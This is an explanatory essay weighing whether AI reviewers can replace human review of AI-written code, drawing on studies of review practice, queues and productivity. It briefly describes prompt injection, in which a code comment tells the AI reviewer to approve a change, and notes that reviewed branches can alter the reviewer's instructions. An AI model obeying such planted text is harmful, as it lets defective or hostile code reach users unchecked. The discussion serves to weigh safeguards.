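# Whether AI review can replace human review of AI-written code

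## What code review is for, and what replacing it would mean

Code review is the inspection of a proposed software change by someone other than its author, usually before the change joins the project's shared code. IBM made it a formal procedure in the 1970s, and until recently both the author and the reviewer were people. AI agents now write much of the code at some companies, and other AI systems inspect it. In September 2026 GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, began to let an AI system's approval count toward the approvals a change needs (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A change can therefore reach users without any person having read it. Whether that is sound practice depends partly on what purposes review served and partly on what people mean by replacing it, which can be any of several quite different arrangements.

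### One change, from writing to release

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 because one line of its program checks for totals "greater than 50". The developer who fixes this is the author of the change. She works on her own copy of the codebase (all of the shop's source code), replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and writes a sentence on what she did and why. A review tool compares her copy with the shared version and shows the differences line by line, in a display programmers call a diff. The edit and its description together make up the change. GitHub calls the change a pull request, or PR, while Meta uses the word "diff" for the whole change as well.

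Submitting the change sets off automated checks, known as continuous integration (CI). A build turns the source code into a program that can run. Tests run parts of that program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Code scanners search the source code for known bad patterns. A failure can block the change. At Google, a developer has to explicitly override a failed check before going further (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, *Modern Code Review*, 2018). If nobody wrote a test for an order of exactly 50 euros, the shop's checks may well have passed both before and after the fix.

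Next a colleague, the reviewer, opens the diff. He may ask whether the total includes discount vouchers, or point out that the checkout page has its own copy of the delivery rule. The author answers or revises the code. Once the reviewer is satisfied, he records his approval, which gives permission to merge. On GitHub, reviewers can comment, approve or request changes, and a project's administrators can require one or more approvals before anything merges. Google splits the permission into three. A colleague confirms that the code does what the author claims and that others can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language confirms that it follows the house style. One person often gives all three approvals, and an author who is both an owner and qualified in the language needs only the colleague's.

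Merging a change, which Meta calls "landing" it, adds it to the shared codebase. Release makes the new version available to users, and may follow minutes or weeks later. A production incident is a failure of the live system that affects users or the business. If a merged change turns out to be wrong, the team can revert, or undo, it. Researchers often count reverts to estimate how many defects were merged. The estimate is rough because a team may fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and some defects go unnoticed.

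### From inspection meetings to lightweight review

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a very different procedure, used at IBM. After studying the material alone, four people met: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. One of them, usually the coder, explained every piece of logic while the others looked for errors. They were not allowed to look for solutions during the meeting. The author then fixed the errors, and the moderator checked the fixes. For systems software, one inspection took about 90 to 100 person-hours.

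Inspections seem to have worked. On a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 82% of all the errors known after later testing and six months of use. This was one small project by two programmers, and the total leaves out any errors that were never found.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline of review meetings to two developments. Studies in the 1990s found that people caught most defects while preparing alone, and contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache, who lived too far apart to meet, reviewed each other's work by email. Google built a web tool for review in 2006, and GitHub, which launched in 2008, popularised the pull request. Automated checks gradually took over catching broken builds and trivial mistakes.

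Sadowski and colleagues studied about 9 million reviewed changes that Google's developers made between 2014 and 2016. The median change touched 24 lines. Changes typically had one reviewer, the median review took under four hours from start to finish, and most changes received no comment beyond permission to merge. We can therefore infer little from Fagan's 82% about the kind of review that AI would replace today.

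### Four purposes

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review has become obsolete, and tests the claim against four commonly cited purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, spreading knowledge among the team, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase is changing. These condense an older list of six motives, which Bacchelli and Bird identified in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) by interviewing and surveying developers and managers at Microsoft. The two motives usually left out are suggesting a better way to solve the problem and sharing ownership, so that more than one person can look after each piece of code.

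Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered the survey, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than named any other reason. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 14% concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Another 29% proposed improvements to code that already worked. These percentages are a poor guide to the comments' value, since one comment about a security hole can matter more than fifty about variable names. Still, the gap between what people expected from review and what they wrote in it was large enough for Bacchelli and Bird to warn against relying on review for quality assurance.

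The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary. In Google's review logs, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer, which fits the idea that review also teaches.

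Some of these purposes are easier to automate than others. A defect can be fixed whether a person or a machine finds it, but knowledge is shared only if a person learns it. The colleague who reviews the delivery fix learns that the rule is in two places. An AI reviewer can write that down but cannot make anyone read it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) similarly says that full automation would look inevitable if review existed only to find defects, but that the choice is much less obvious once shared knowledge and the training of junior engineers count too.

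### Author agents and AI reviewers

An author agent is an AI system that writes a change. It uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of the same. It is called an agent because it works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and trying again based on the results. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, describes how this usually works. A person hands over a task, such as a bug report. The agent edits the code in a temporary, isolated copy of the project, where it can also run tests and scanners, and then opens a pull request with a description. If people comment, it revises the change. The shop's developer could type that orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, and get the one-line change back.

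An AI reviewer is an AI system that inspects a change and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. GitHub's version combines the diff, its title and description, and any project instructions into a single prompt, then posts the model's output as comments on particular lines. According to GitHub, the project instructions come from the branch under review, so a change can alter the instructions used to review it. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for a competing product, describes a more elaborate process. Several agents read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step checks every suspected bug against the code's actual behaviour before anything is posted. These reviews take 20 minutes on average. AI reviewers also inspect the work of author agents from the same company. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its reviewer would fully review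 changes from GitHub's own author agent, which had previously received only a limited review.

An AI reviewer differs from the automated checks, although both run on every change without anyone asking. A test fails when the program gives a wrong answer to one particular input, and a scanner flags code that matches a rule somebody wrote in advance. Tests and scanners should give the same result each time they run on the same code, and they cannot report a fault that their inputs or rules do not cover. An AI reviewer is not limited to a fixed list of inputs or rules. It can compare the code with the author's description of it, and it might flag that the checkout page still says "over 50 euros".

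That freedom makes AI review less reliable. GitHub warns that its reviewer misses problems, especially in large or complex changes, and sometimes reports problems that do not exist. A passing test confirms a specific behaviour, but how much a developer can conclude from an AI review that finds nothing depends on the reviewer's detection rate, the share of known defects that it finds. A language model's output can also vary from run to run, so Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic" fits scanners better. In practice, teams use both AI review and conventional tools. GitHub (2025) began combining its model with conventional scanners, and Anthropic's sample instructions tell the AI reviewer to leave formatting and type errors to CI.

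### Five arrangements

In the strict sense, human review means that a person other than the author inspects a change before it merges. AI replaces human review to the extent that changes merge on an AI reviewer's verdict instead. Much of the dispute about "AI code review" comes from people using the phrase to mean different things.

In the mildest arrangement, AI comments on the code and a person approves it. GitHub's reviewer works this way unless an administrator changes the setting. When Anthropic launched its own reviewer in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approval was "still a human call". This arrangement doesn't replace human review, as long as the person who approves the code also reads it.

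A company can also let AI approve only low-risk changes. This requires risk-based triage, in which a classifier (a model or a set of rules) sorts changes by expected harm and sends the riskier ones to people. GitHub's new setting allows a crude version, since administrators can choose which files the AI may approve. They might include the help pages but not the payment code, for example. Houck describes a much more elaborate system at Meta that has already landed more than 331,000 changes. AI fully replaces human review only for changes classified as low-risk, so a great deal depends on where the company sets the threshold. Monperrus's proposal also belongs in this category, despite its title. He would have agents sign off on the vast majority of changes and keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel design decisions and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

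If only the author reads a change, human review is gone because no second person has looked at it, whether or not an AI reviewer takes that person's place. When an agent writes the code, the developer who requested it is still more like an author than a reviewer, even if she is the first person to read it, because she framed the task. If she misunderstood the shop's delivery promise, the agent's code will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and she will probably approve it. GitHub treats her as an author, for this reason or a similar one. She can approve the agent's pull request, but her approval does not count toward the required number. A company that drops this rule has replaced human review, even if someone reads every line.

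Under a bolder policy, AI approves every change and people read only a sample, usually after the merge. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about agents' work, describes a ladder of autonomy that starts with a person applying every change by hand. The top level is similar to the sampling policy: agents merge and release within limits that people set, people review the audit records, and the agents automatically lose the privilege if results get worse. This completely replaces human review before merging. Sampling can show how often things go wrong, but it is a weak way to stop any particular mistake. If people read one merged change in twenty, picked at random, a given bad change has a 95% chance of not being read, and any they do catch are already in the codebase.

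Finally, on some teams nobody reads the code. People describe what they want and judge the running software by what it does. Every change is then an unread change, meaning that no person, not even its author, read the code before it merged. AI may still review the code, but this goes further than replacing the human reviewer, because authors and auditors stop reading the code too.

### Reviewed, approved and read

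Suppose the reviewer in the shop example opens the one-line diff, sees that the automated checks have passed, and clicks "approve" after ten seconds. GitHub records an approval, and any statistic on reviewed changes will include this one. Ten seconds is enough to read the line, but not enough to find out whether the total includes vouchers or whether the checkout page repeats the rule. An approval at Google is supposed to mean that the code does what it claims and that others can understand it, but this reviewer can vouch only that others can understand it.

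If the diff were 400 lines long and the reviewer still approved it in ten seconds, the record would look the same, but he would have approved the change without reading it. If an agent wrote those lines and the developer who requested them didn't read them either, no human would have read the change, even though the record shows that one approved it.

This can happen with short changes too. Anthropic describes a one-line edit to one of its live services that would have broken authentication, the step that establishes who a user is. Edits of that kind normally get a quick approval, but Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged this one, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic chose the anecdote to advertise its product, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show that a person can read every word of a change and still miss what it will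 do.

Records can also miss reviews that took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review activity on 61% of them. The paper adds that maintainers may have inspected some of these without leaving a comment.

A rule that a person must approve every change guarantees only that someone clicks the approve button. If reviewers click it after ten seconds, a company whose policy is that AI comments and a person approves is already close to letting the AI approve everything. It would lose less protection by switching to AI approval than its written policy suggests.

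## The argument for replacing human reviewers

If many approvals are formalities anyway, a company might do better to drop them and let AI do the checking. The strongest published case for this comes from Monperrus, a software-engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, whose paper appeared in June 2026. It reports no new experiment. Monperrus draws on earlier studies to support three premises:

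1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than people, and on far more changes.
2. Having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end, because approval becomes a formality and the queue of waiting changes keeps growing.
3. For routine changes, what one more human comment adds no longer covers its cost.

He concludes that agents should sign off on most changes, including small features, bug fixes, updates to outside libraries and refactors (rewrites that leave a program's behaviour unchanged). The online shop's delivery fix is one of these changes.

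The paper's conclusion depends mainly on how well AI finds defects. People may well approve agents' code without reading it, but that doesn't make AI better at finding defects. A human comment is poor value only if AI has already found most of what the person would have found. The paper's citations are weakest on AI's ability to find defects.

### What agents can take over

Monperrus argues that people spot surface problems but often miss deeper logical faults. He says an agent can trace how data moves through a program, compare a change with the whole test suite and the history of each function, and do this for every change without getting tired. His main evidence that agents are good enough is SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project and tests whether its fix works. Scores rose from about 1.7% to more than 70% by late 2025.

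SWE-bench measures how well agents fix reported problems, though, rather than how well they review code. An agent that reads "orders of exactly 50 euros are charged for delivery" knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look, while a reviewer has to work out whether a change has anything wrong with it at all. The scores are also hard to compare over time, since the early ones come from the full benchmark and the later ones from a curated subset, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI said that this subset had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Agents have clearly become much better programmers, and some of that skill must carry over to reviewing, but SWE-bench doesn't measure how much.

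Monperrus also cites two studies of AI review, from 2022 and 2023. He says one found that a model's comments were often at least as good as those of trained human reviewers. Both studies predate current agents, which are far more capable, so their age probably helps his case. But matching human comments is a modest standard, given how few of those in Bacchelli and Bird's sample concerned defects. A longer draft on Monperrus's website concedes the problem and calls for a benchmark of changes with known defects. It says that without one, claims that agents are better or worse than people rest on "proxy evidence".

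The premise needs little support for style and conventions, because formatters and scanners have long done much of this work. A language model can also check, for example, whether names are consistent.

Sharing knowledge is harder to hand over to agents. Monperrus proposes that they write explanations and summaries whenever a change merges. He admits that teams would lose informal conversations, and suggests making up for them with pair programming (two developers working on code together) and structured mentoring. Those also take developers' time, which he doesn't subtract from the savings. He lists keeping the team aware of changes to the codebase as a purpose of review, but never argues that agents can serve it. Even Martin (2026), a developer who describes giving up reading code in *Human PR Review Is Next*, calls the loss of learning and team awareness real. So agents can't yet serve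 every purpose of review, but a company could still drop human review if it found other ways for its developers to learn the codebase.

### Formal approvals and growing queues

Monperrus thinks human review of agents' code gives no real assurance because an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error among them. He says the reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass, and checking it properly would take too long. He cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft in support, but it cannot show how people review code written by agents.

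More recent evidence is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for code written by people. The drop suggests that developers became more careful, but the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

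Of the agents' pull requests, 40.1% were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work.

The claim about queues also has a weak citation, a 2023 experiment that timed developers on a task but did not count their pull requests. The claim still holds, because if agents multiply the amount of code and the hours for reading it stay the same, changes wait longer, reviewers read faster, or some changes go unread. GitHub's 2026 guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* opposes replacing human reviewers, but it also says that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch and that human review capacity has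 not kept up.

However, a growing queue does not by itself justify letting AI approve changes. A company could limit how many changes its agents submit, or have its developers spend more of their day reviewing, though either would reduce the time that agents save. If reviewers approve changes without reading them because they have too much to read, sending them fewer should help. Monperrus's own exceptions, which keep human approval for high-risk changes, make sense only if people who have less to review will review it properly.

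### The value of one more comment

According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. As AI finds more defects, fewer are left for human reviewers, whose time costs as much as before. At some point human review stops being worth it, and he says we have already passed that point, though he doesn't estimate where it is.

Suppose that 100 changes contain ten defects and the AI reviewer finds eight. If people then spend 20 minutes on each change and find one of the remaining two, they have spent about 33 hours to find one defect. That is far too long for a misspelled label, but it may be worthwhile for a security hole or an error that overcharges thousands of customers. If the AI had found only five defects and people had found four of the other five, each of those four would have taken about eight hours to find. Whether human review is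 worthwhile therefore depends on the AI's detection rate, how many of its missed defects people would catch, and how much damage a missed defect does. This calculation leaves out anything people learned from reading the changes.

If AI gets good enough, it will no longer be worthwhile for people to read routine changes to find defects. This reasoning is sound even without citations, but Monperrus hasn't shown that AI is already that good.

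Monperrus is wrong to call AI reviews deterministic, but this doesn't weaken the argument much, since people are inconsistent too. Variation in AI reviews matters more for how a company sets up its approvals, because if an author agent can resubmit a change without limit, a bad change may eventually be approved by chance.

### The objections Monperrus answers

One of the five objections the paper discusses is that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change where a person would have said they were unsure. Monperrus proposes running several agents, perhaps using different models, and requiring them to agree. He would also train AI reviewers to report when they are unsure. Running several agents helps only to the extent that they miss different defects, and he accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots. He recommends specialised AI reviewers for security.

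He has no such remedy for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the code, such as a comment telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. No known defence fully solves this, and he points out that human reviewers were never vulnerable to it.

Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits the long-term design of a system. Monperrus replies that reviewers rarely comment on this, and that it belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. He similarly argues that a company should deal with ethical concerns, such as privacy, when it sets the requirements and when it monitors the running software. This is reasonable for companies that do these things. On a team that doesn't, the pull request may be the only place anyone would notice that a change collects more personal data than it should.

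To keep AI approvals accountable, he would govern them like any other automated check, with people stepping in when a change is risky or the agents are unsure. Nobody signs off on each passing test either. But a person decided what the test should check and can be asked why, whereas nobody decided in advance why an AI reviewer should approve a particular change.

### GitHub and Graphite: someone has to own the trade-offs

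GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) argues that developers will always make the final decision to merge. After interviewing developers about how they review code, GitHub concluded that AI can explain a trade-off, but a person has to choose, based on what the organisation wants. Whoever merges the change is then accountable for it. GitHub thinks weighing design choices, mentoring, and deciding whether to build something at all will remain human tasks.

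In the online shop, the delivery rule exists in two places. The developer could correct both copies today, or spend a week moving the rule to one place so that it can never become inconsistent again. An AI reviewer can explain the advantages of each option. The better choice may depend on whether the shop plans to end free delivery next month, and perhaps nobody has written that down.

Greg Foster, a co-founder of the code-review company Graphite, argues that an AI reviewer could search the codebase, old pull requests and the company's chat messages and still not know that a meeting with an important customer had changed the plans. He also points out that generated code is easier to check than a review, because you can run the code to see whether it works, while a review that missed a bug looks much like a review of code that had none. He would treat AI review as "fuzzy CI", a more flexible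 kind of automated check whose findings a person still has to judge.

Foster's other main argument is about responsibility. When a company investigates a production incident, it talks to the author and the reviewer, and Foster wants an engineer who can say they reviewed the code and missed the bug. But an engineer may not need to read every change to be responsible for it. A manager can answer for work she didn't inspect, and a company could make someone answer for its AI reviewer in the same way. Foster's argument is stronger if being responsible makes people read more carefully. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample believe it does, though this is their opinion and not a measured result.

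The point about missing information seems to me the harder one for Monperrus to answer, but it assumes that the reviewer has the information and uses it, which someone who approves a change after ten seconds does not do.

Both companies sell AI review tools and would profit if customers relied more on AI, but they also sell the software in which people review code, which would be worth less if people stopped. In December 2025 Graphite agreed to join Cursor, which sells coding agents (Lutsky, *Building the future of software development with Cursor*, 2025). Foster did not change his mind afterwards. In a January podcast interview, Metacast's *From Inner to Outer Loop* (2026), he predicted that within three years engineers would write almost no code themselves but would still read it before release, partly because many companies have to meet security standards that call for review. He acknowledged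 that some AI start-ups might leave all of it to AI. GitHub has gone further and now lets customers count an AI approval toward the required number of approvals, although it cancels the AI approval if anyone adds new code afterwards.

The argument doesn't depend on what these companies sell. In *Fragments* (2026), Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, quotes the developer David Poll, who says that review is mainly for deciding whether a change should be part of the product. Fowler largely agrees, and sees review as a way of keeping the codebase healthy.

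A developer who already runs several AI reviewers on every change reaches a similar view in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* (2026), a reply to Monperrus. The developer accepts that agents are better at line-by-line inspection, but objects that Monperrus treats human judgement as an occasional exception. Agents check code against a specification, and someone has to decide whether the specification describes the right thing. The developer argues that every change that matters requires this decision, not just the few that an agent escalates.

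### Aviator: review the plan

If people should keep making the judgements, a pull request may be the wrong place to make them. By the time the shop's developer sees 500 lines of code, the agent has already built what it understood her to want. Ankit Jain, who runs the developer-tools company Aviator, therefore wants people to review the plan and machines to check the code. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, a March 2026 guest essay for Latent Space, he proposed that people approve specifications and acceptance criteria (statements that the finished software must satisfy) before an agent starts work. Tests and a separate AI agent would then check the result. A person would still review changes to login code, database structure or outside libraries.

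Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* describes a trial in which a team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent checked the code against the criteria in six minutes and reported that 60 passed, four failed and one passed in part. Reviewing the specification also caught problems that would otherwise have meant starting again. The results are encouraging, but they come from one trial by a company with a product to sell, and Aviator doesn't report whether a person confirmed the 60 passes or looked for faults that the criteria didn't mention.

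The main difficulty is that a plan can leave out details that affect how the code behaves. A shop's plan might specify free shipping for orders of 50 euros or more, and a colleague who reads it would probably approve. If it doesn't specify whether the total counts before or after a voucher, the agent has to choose, and someone who reads only the plan won't know which it chose. One reader of Jain's essay objected that a complete specification is harder to write than the code itself.

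Jain later accepted part of this. In Aviator's *How to kill the code review* (July 2026), he writes that specifications written in advance are wrong in ways nobody can see yet, because building the software raises many small decisions that the specifications didn't anticipate. He now wants to collect those decisions from the developer's conversation with the agent and have a person review them together with the test results. That would catch the voucher problem if the agent had asked about it, but not if the agent had chosen an answer without asking.

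His company now sells a tool for this, so he too has an interest in the outcome. He estimates that teams could turn about three-quarters of their review comments into automatic checks, and that the rest need judgement. Aviator's *Move code review before the code* (2026), written with Vanitha Kumar of the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that some teams review only the specification, some review everything and know that this slows the work down, and some review nothing and test the running software.

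### What the dispute turns on

Part of this disagreement is about values. No measurement can settle how much a company should care that somebody understands its code. But much of it is about facts, and the people doing the work disagree about those too. When Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, they found practitioners divided on whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, and more or less secure. These are the questions that matter most:

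1. How long do changes wait for human review, and how much does the waiting cost? If most reviews take only a few hours, there is less to gain from removing them.
2. How often do people read the code they approve, and what do they find when they do? AI approval gives up little if the answers are "rarely" and "not much".
3. What share of known defects do AI reviewers find, and how many of those they miss would a person have caught?
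4. Does a second AI system catch the first one's mistakes, or do they tend to miss the same things?
5. Where companies have let AI approve changes, have more defects and security holes reached users?
6. Can software tell in advance which changes are risky? Monperrus and Jain both rely on this, and so does anyone who wants people to review only the changes that matter.
7. Can acceptance criteria and tests of the running software reveal the problems that a person would have noticed in the code?
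8. Do developers who stop reading code lose the ability to repair it, or to judge whether an agent's plan makes sense?
9. Does making a named person responsible for a change lead to better software, even if that person hasn't read it?

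## What waiting for human reviewers costs

Monperrus thinks human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth. The company pays for the hours reviewers spend reading, and finished changes sit idle until someone reads them. Reading time and delay need separate estimates, because a team can shorten the delay without reading any less, for example by reviewing changes sooner.

### How a queue builds up

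Suppose a team of four developers can review 50 changes a week and writes about 50. With author agents, it starts writing 80. The review queue then grows by 30 changes a week and reaches 120 after four weeks. A change that joins the end of the queue at that point waits almost two and a half weeks, and the wait keeps growing as long as more than 50 changes arrive each week.

An AI reviewer could stop the queue from growing by approving 30 of the 80 changes. If it approved 40, people would have time to review the other 40 and ten from the backlog, which would be gone after 12 weeks.

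The team could also spend more time on review. At 20 minutes each, 50 reviews take about 17 hours, or 10% of the four developers' combined working week. Eighty reviews take 27 hours, or 17%. Ten more hours of reading seems worthwhile for 30 more changes. But at three times the original volume, review would take almost a third of the team's time, and at ten times it would take more hours than the team works. So whether human review is a dead end, as Monperrus says, depends on how much code the agents produce.

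It also depends on how long each review takes, and changes are getting bigger. The median change among customers of DX, a developer-analytics company, grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. If bigger changes limited the team to 40 reviews a week, its queue would reach 160 after four weeks instead of 120.

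### The most that removing review could save

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process cannot save more time than that step takes. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Removing the step makes the process 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast.

At 15%, the top of Monperrus's range, review takes six hours of a 40-hour week. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code makes up another 25 to 35% of the work, or about 12 hours. The remaining 22 hours go to meetings, debugging, documentation and working out what to build. The table shows how long the same week's work would take with and without human review.

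| | With review | Without review | Extra output from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 40 hours | 34 hours | 18% |
| Agents make writing and testing four times as fast | 31 hours | 25 hours | 24% |
| Writing and testing take no time | 28 hours | 22 hours | 27% |

Review matters more as writing code gets faster, but the gain from dropping it never exceeds 27% in this example, because the other 22 hours of work remain. The real gain would be smaller, since developers also spend time on AI reviewers' comments. The gain could be larger if agents took over much of the debugging and documentation.

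Waiting can matter much more than these hours suggest. A feature might take ten changes, each building on the one before. If an agent needs an hour for each change and a colleague takes a day to approve it, the feature takes about 11 working days. Without the waits, it takes just over one. This is the best case for removing human review, and it assumes nobody starts the next change until the last one has merged. In practice, developers can often work on something else while they wait, or build on the unapproved change and risk having to redo some work.

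How much harm a delay does also depends on the change. While the online shop's delivery fix waits for review, the shop overcharges everyone whose order comes to exactly 50 euros, but a spelling correction on the help page can wait until Friday. A team can avoid the most harmful delays by reviewing urgent fixes first, without skipping review.

### How long changes wait

At Google a decade ago, the median review took under four hours. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) analysed pull requests to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. In the third of the periods it compares, the median vLLM change took 1.04 days to merge, but the slowest tenth took at least 16.8 days. For SGLang, the figures were 0.62 and 14.3 days. Contributors probably spent some of that time revising their changes.

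The paper suggests that the slow changes may be the architecturally significant ones, which need long discussions. Monperrus would still have people review changes like these. If AI approves only routine changes, it will mostly speed up changes that already merge within about a day. The slow changes would benefit if reviewers used the time they saved to get to them sooner.

Waits may be getting longer at companies that produce a lot of AI-written code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that a falling share of changes at the company gets a review within 24 hours. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 38%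 said review cycles had slowed since AI was adopted, and 25% said they had sped up. The survey measured opinions, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored it.

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so at many of these organisations developers review code in addition to the AI.

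### Changes merged

People who say that AI makes software teams more productive may mean that teams merge more changes, merge them sooner, release more features, or give users something more valuable. The shop's developer could submit the two copies of the delivery rule as separate changes, which would double the number of changes without helping any customer. A change can merge within minutes and then wait weeks for the next release, and a new feature can reach every customer even if none of them wants it.

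*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the number of changes. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The changes also got bigger, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting up their work.

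AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers think most companies would gain less.

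The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. This created the same kind of queue as in the earlier example, and the company dealt with it mostly by relying less on people. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and approved about half of all changes without comment, as before.

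Human review itself did not get faster. Among changes that a reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Average waits fell because fewer changes went through review with written comments.

The company reached its target while people read a smaller share of its code. We can't tell from the study how much output the company would have lost by keeping human review at 89% and giving reviewers more time, because nobody tried that.

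### Time to merge

The software company Atlassian merged changes sooner with an AI reviewer, RovoDev, while keeping its human reviewers. RovoDev comments on changes, but people still decide whether to approve them. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared 43,633 pull requests that received AI comments with 42,981 that did not, all from the first seven months of 2025. The median time to merge was 14.35 hours with AI comments, 31% less than the 20.73 hours without them.

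Atlassian did not assign changes to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in the size or difficulty of their changes. The researchers therefore looked at 77 weeks of data from before and after the tool's wide release, and found that merge times fell significantly afterwards. Something else at Atlassian could have changed around the same time, but the two results together make it likely that the tool helped. It may have helped by letting authors fix some problems before a colleague opened the change.

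Pull requests with AI comments also received fewer comments from people, an average of 2.87 instead of 4.45. The paper describes this as a lighter workload. It could also mean that reviewers looked less carefully once the AI had commented, which would make the time saved less valuable.

Merge times can also fall because nobody reviews the code. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, changes that people made with AI closed sooner, on average, than changes made by either alone. Most of these joint changes closed without an explicit review. A company that measures only its merge times could mistake missing reviews for more efficient reviewing.

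### Releases and users

AI tools increase the amount of code developers produce much more than the number of software releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. Together, three generations of AI tools increased commits (saved sets of edits, one or more of which make up a pull request) by 180%. Pull requests rose by about 150%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

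The contrast between 180% and 30% is somewhat exaggerated. The 180% figure includes commits by agents that work unattended, while the 30% figure excludes these agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. A release can also contain more features than it used to, so counting releases may understate how much new software reached users, but the gap between 140% and 30% is still large.

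Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If human effort stays fixed, an unlimited supply from the previous stage can multiply a stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), provided σ is below 1. Here θ measures how strongly output responds to a larger supply, and σ measures how easily that supply can replace human effort. When σ is 0.5, the limit is 1 / (1 − θ), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. They estimate θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which gives a limit of about 1.6, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by less than 60%.

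This supports the idea that human work limits what companies gain from AI, but it doesn't show that code review is the main limit. Between a pull request and a release, people also test the product, fix what they find and decide when to publish. We also can't use the model to judge whether companies can safely drop human review, because it assumes how much review AI's work needs. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer's advice includes moving people to the later stages where work piles up. For a team with too many changes to review, that could mean more human review.

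The effect on users looks even smaller. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, on the App Store or in the stores for Android apps and Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

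The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them. Either way, approving the code sooner would not have helped much. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where getting a fix or a missing feature sooner may be worth more. The shop's delivery fix is valuable even though it attracts no new customers.

### Repair, and the price of AI review

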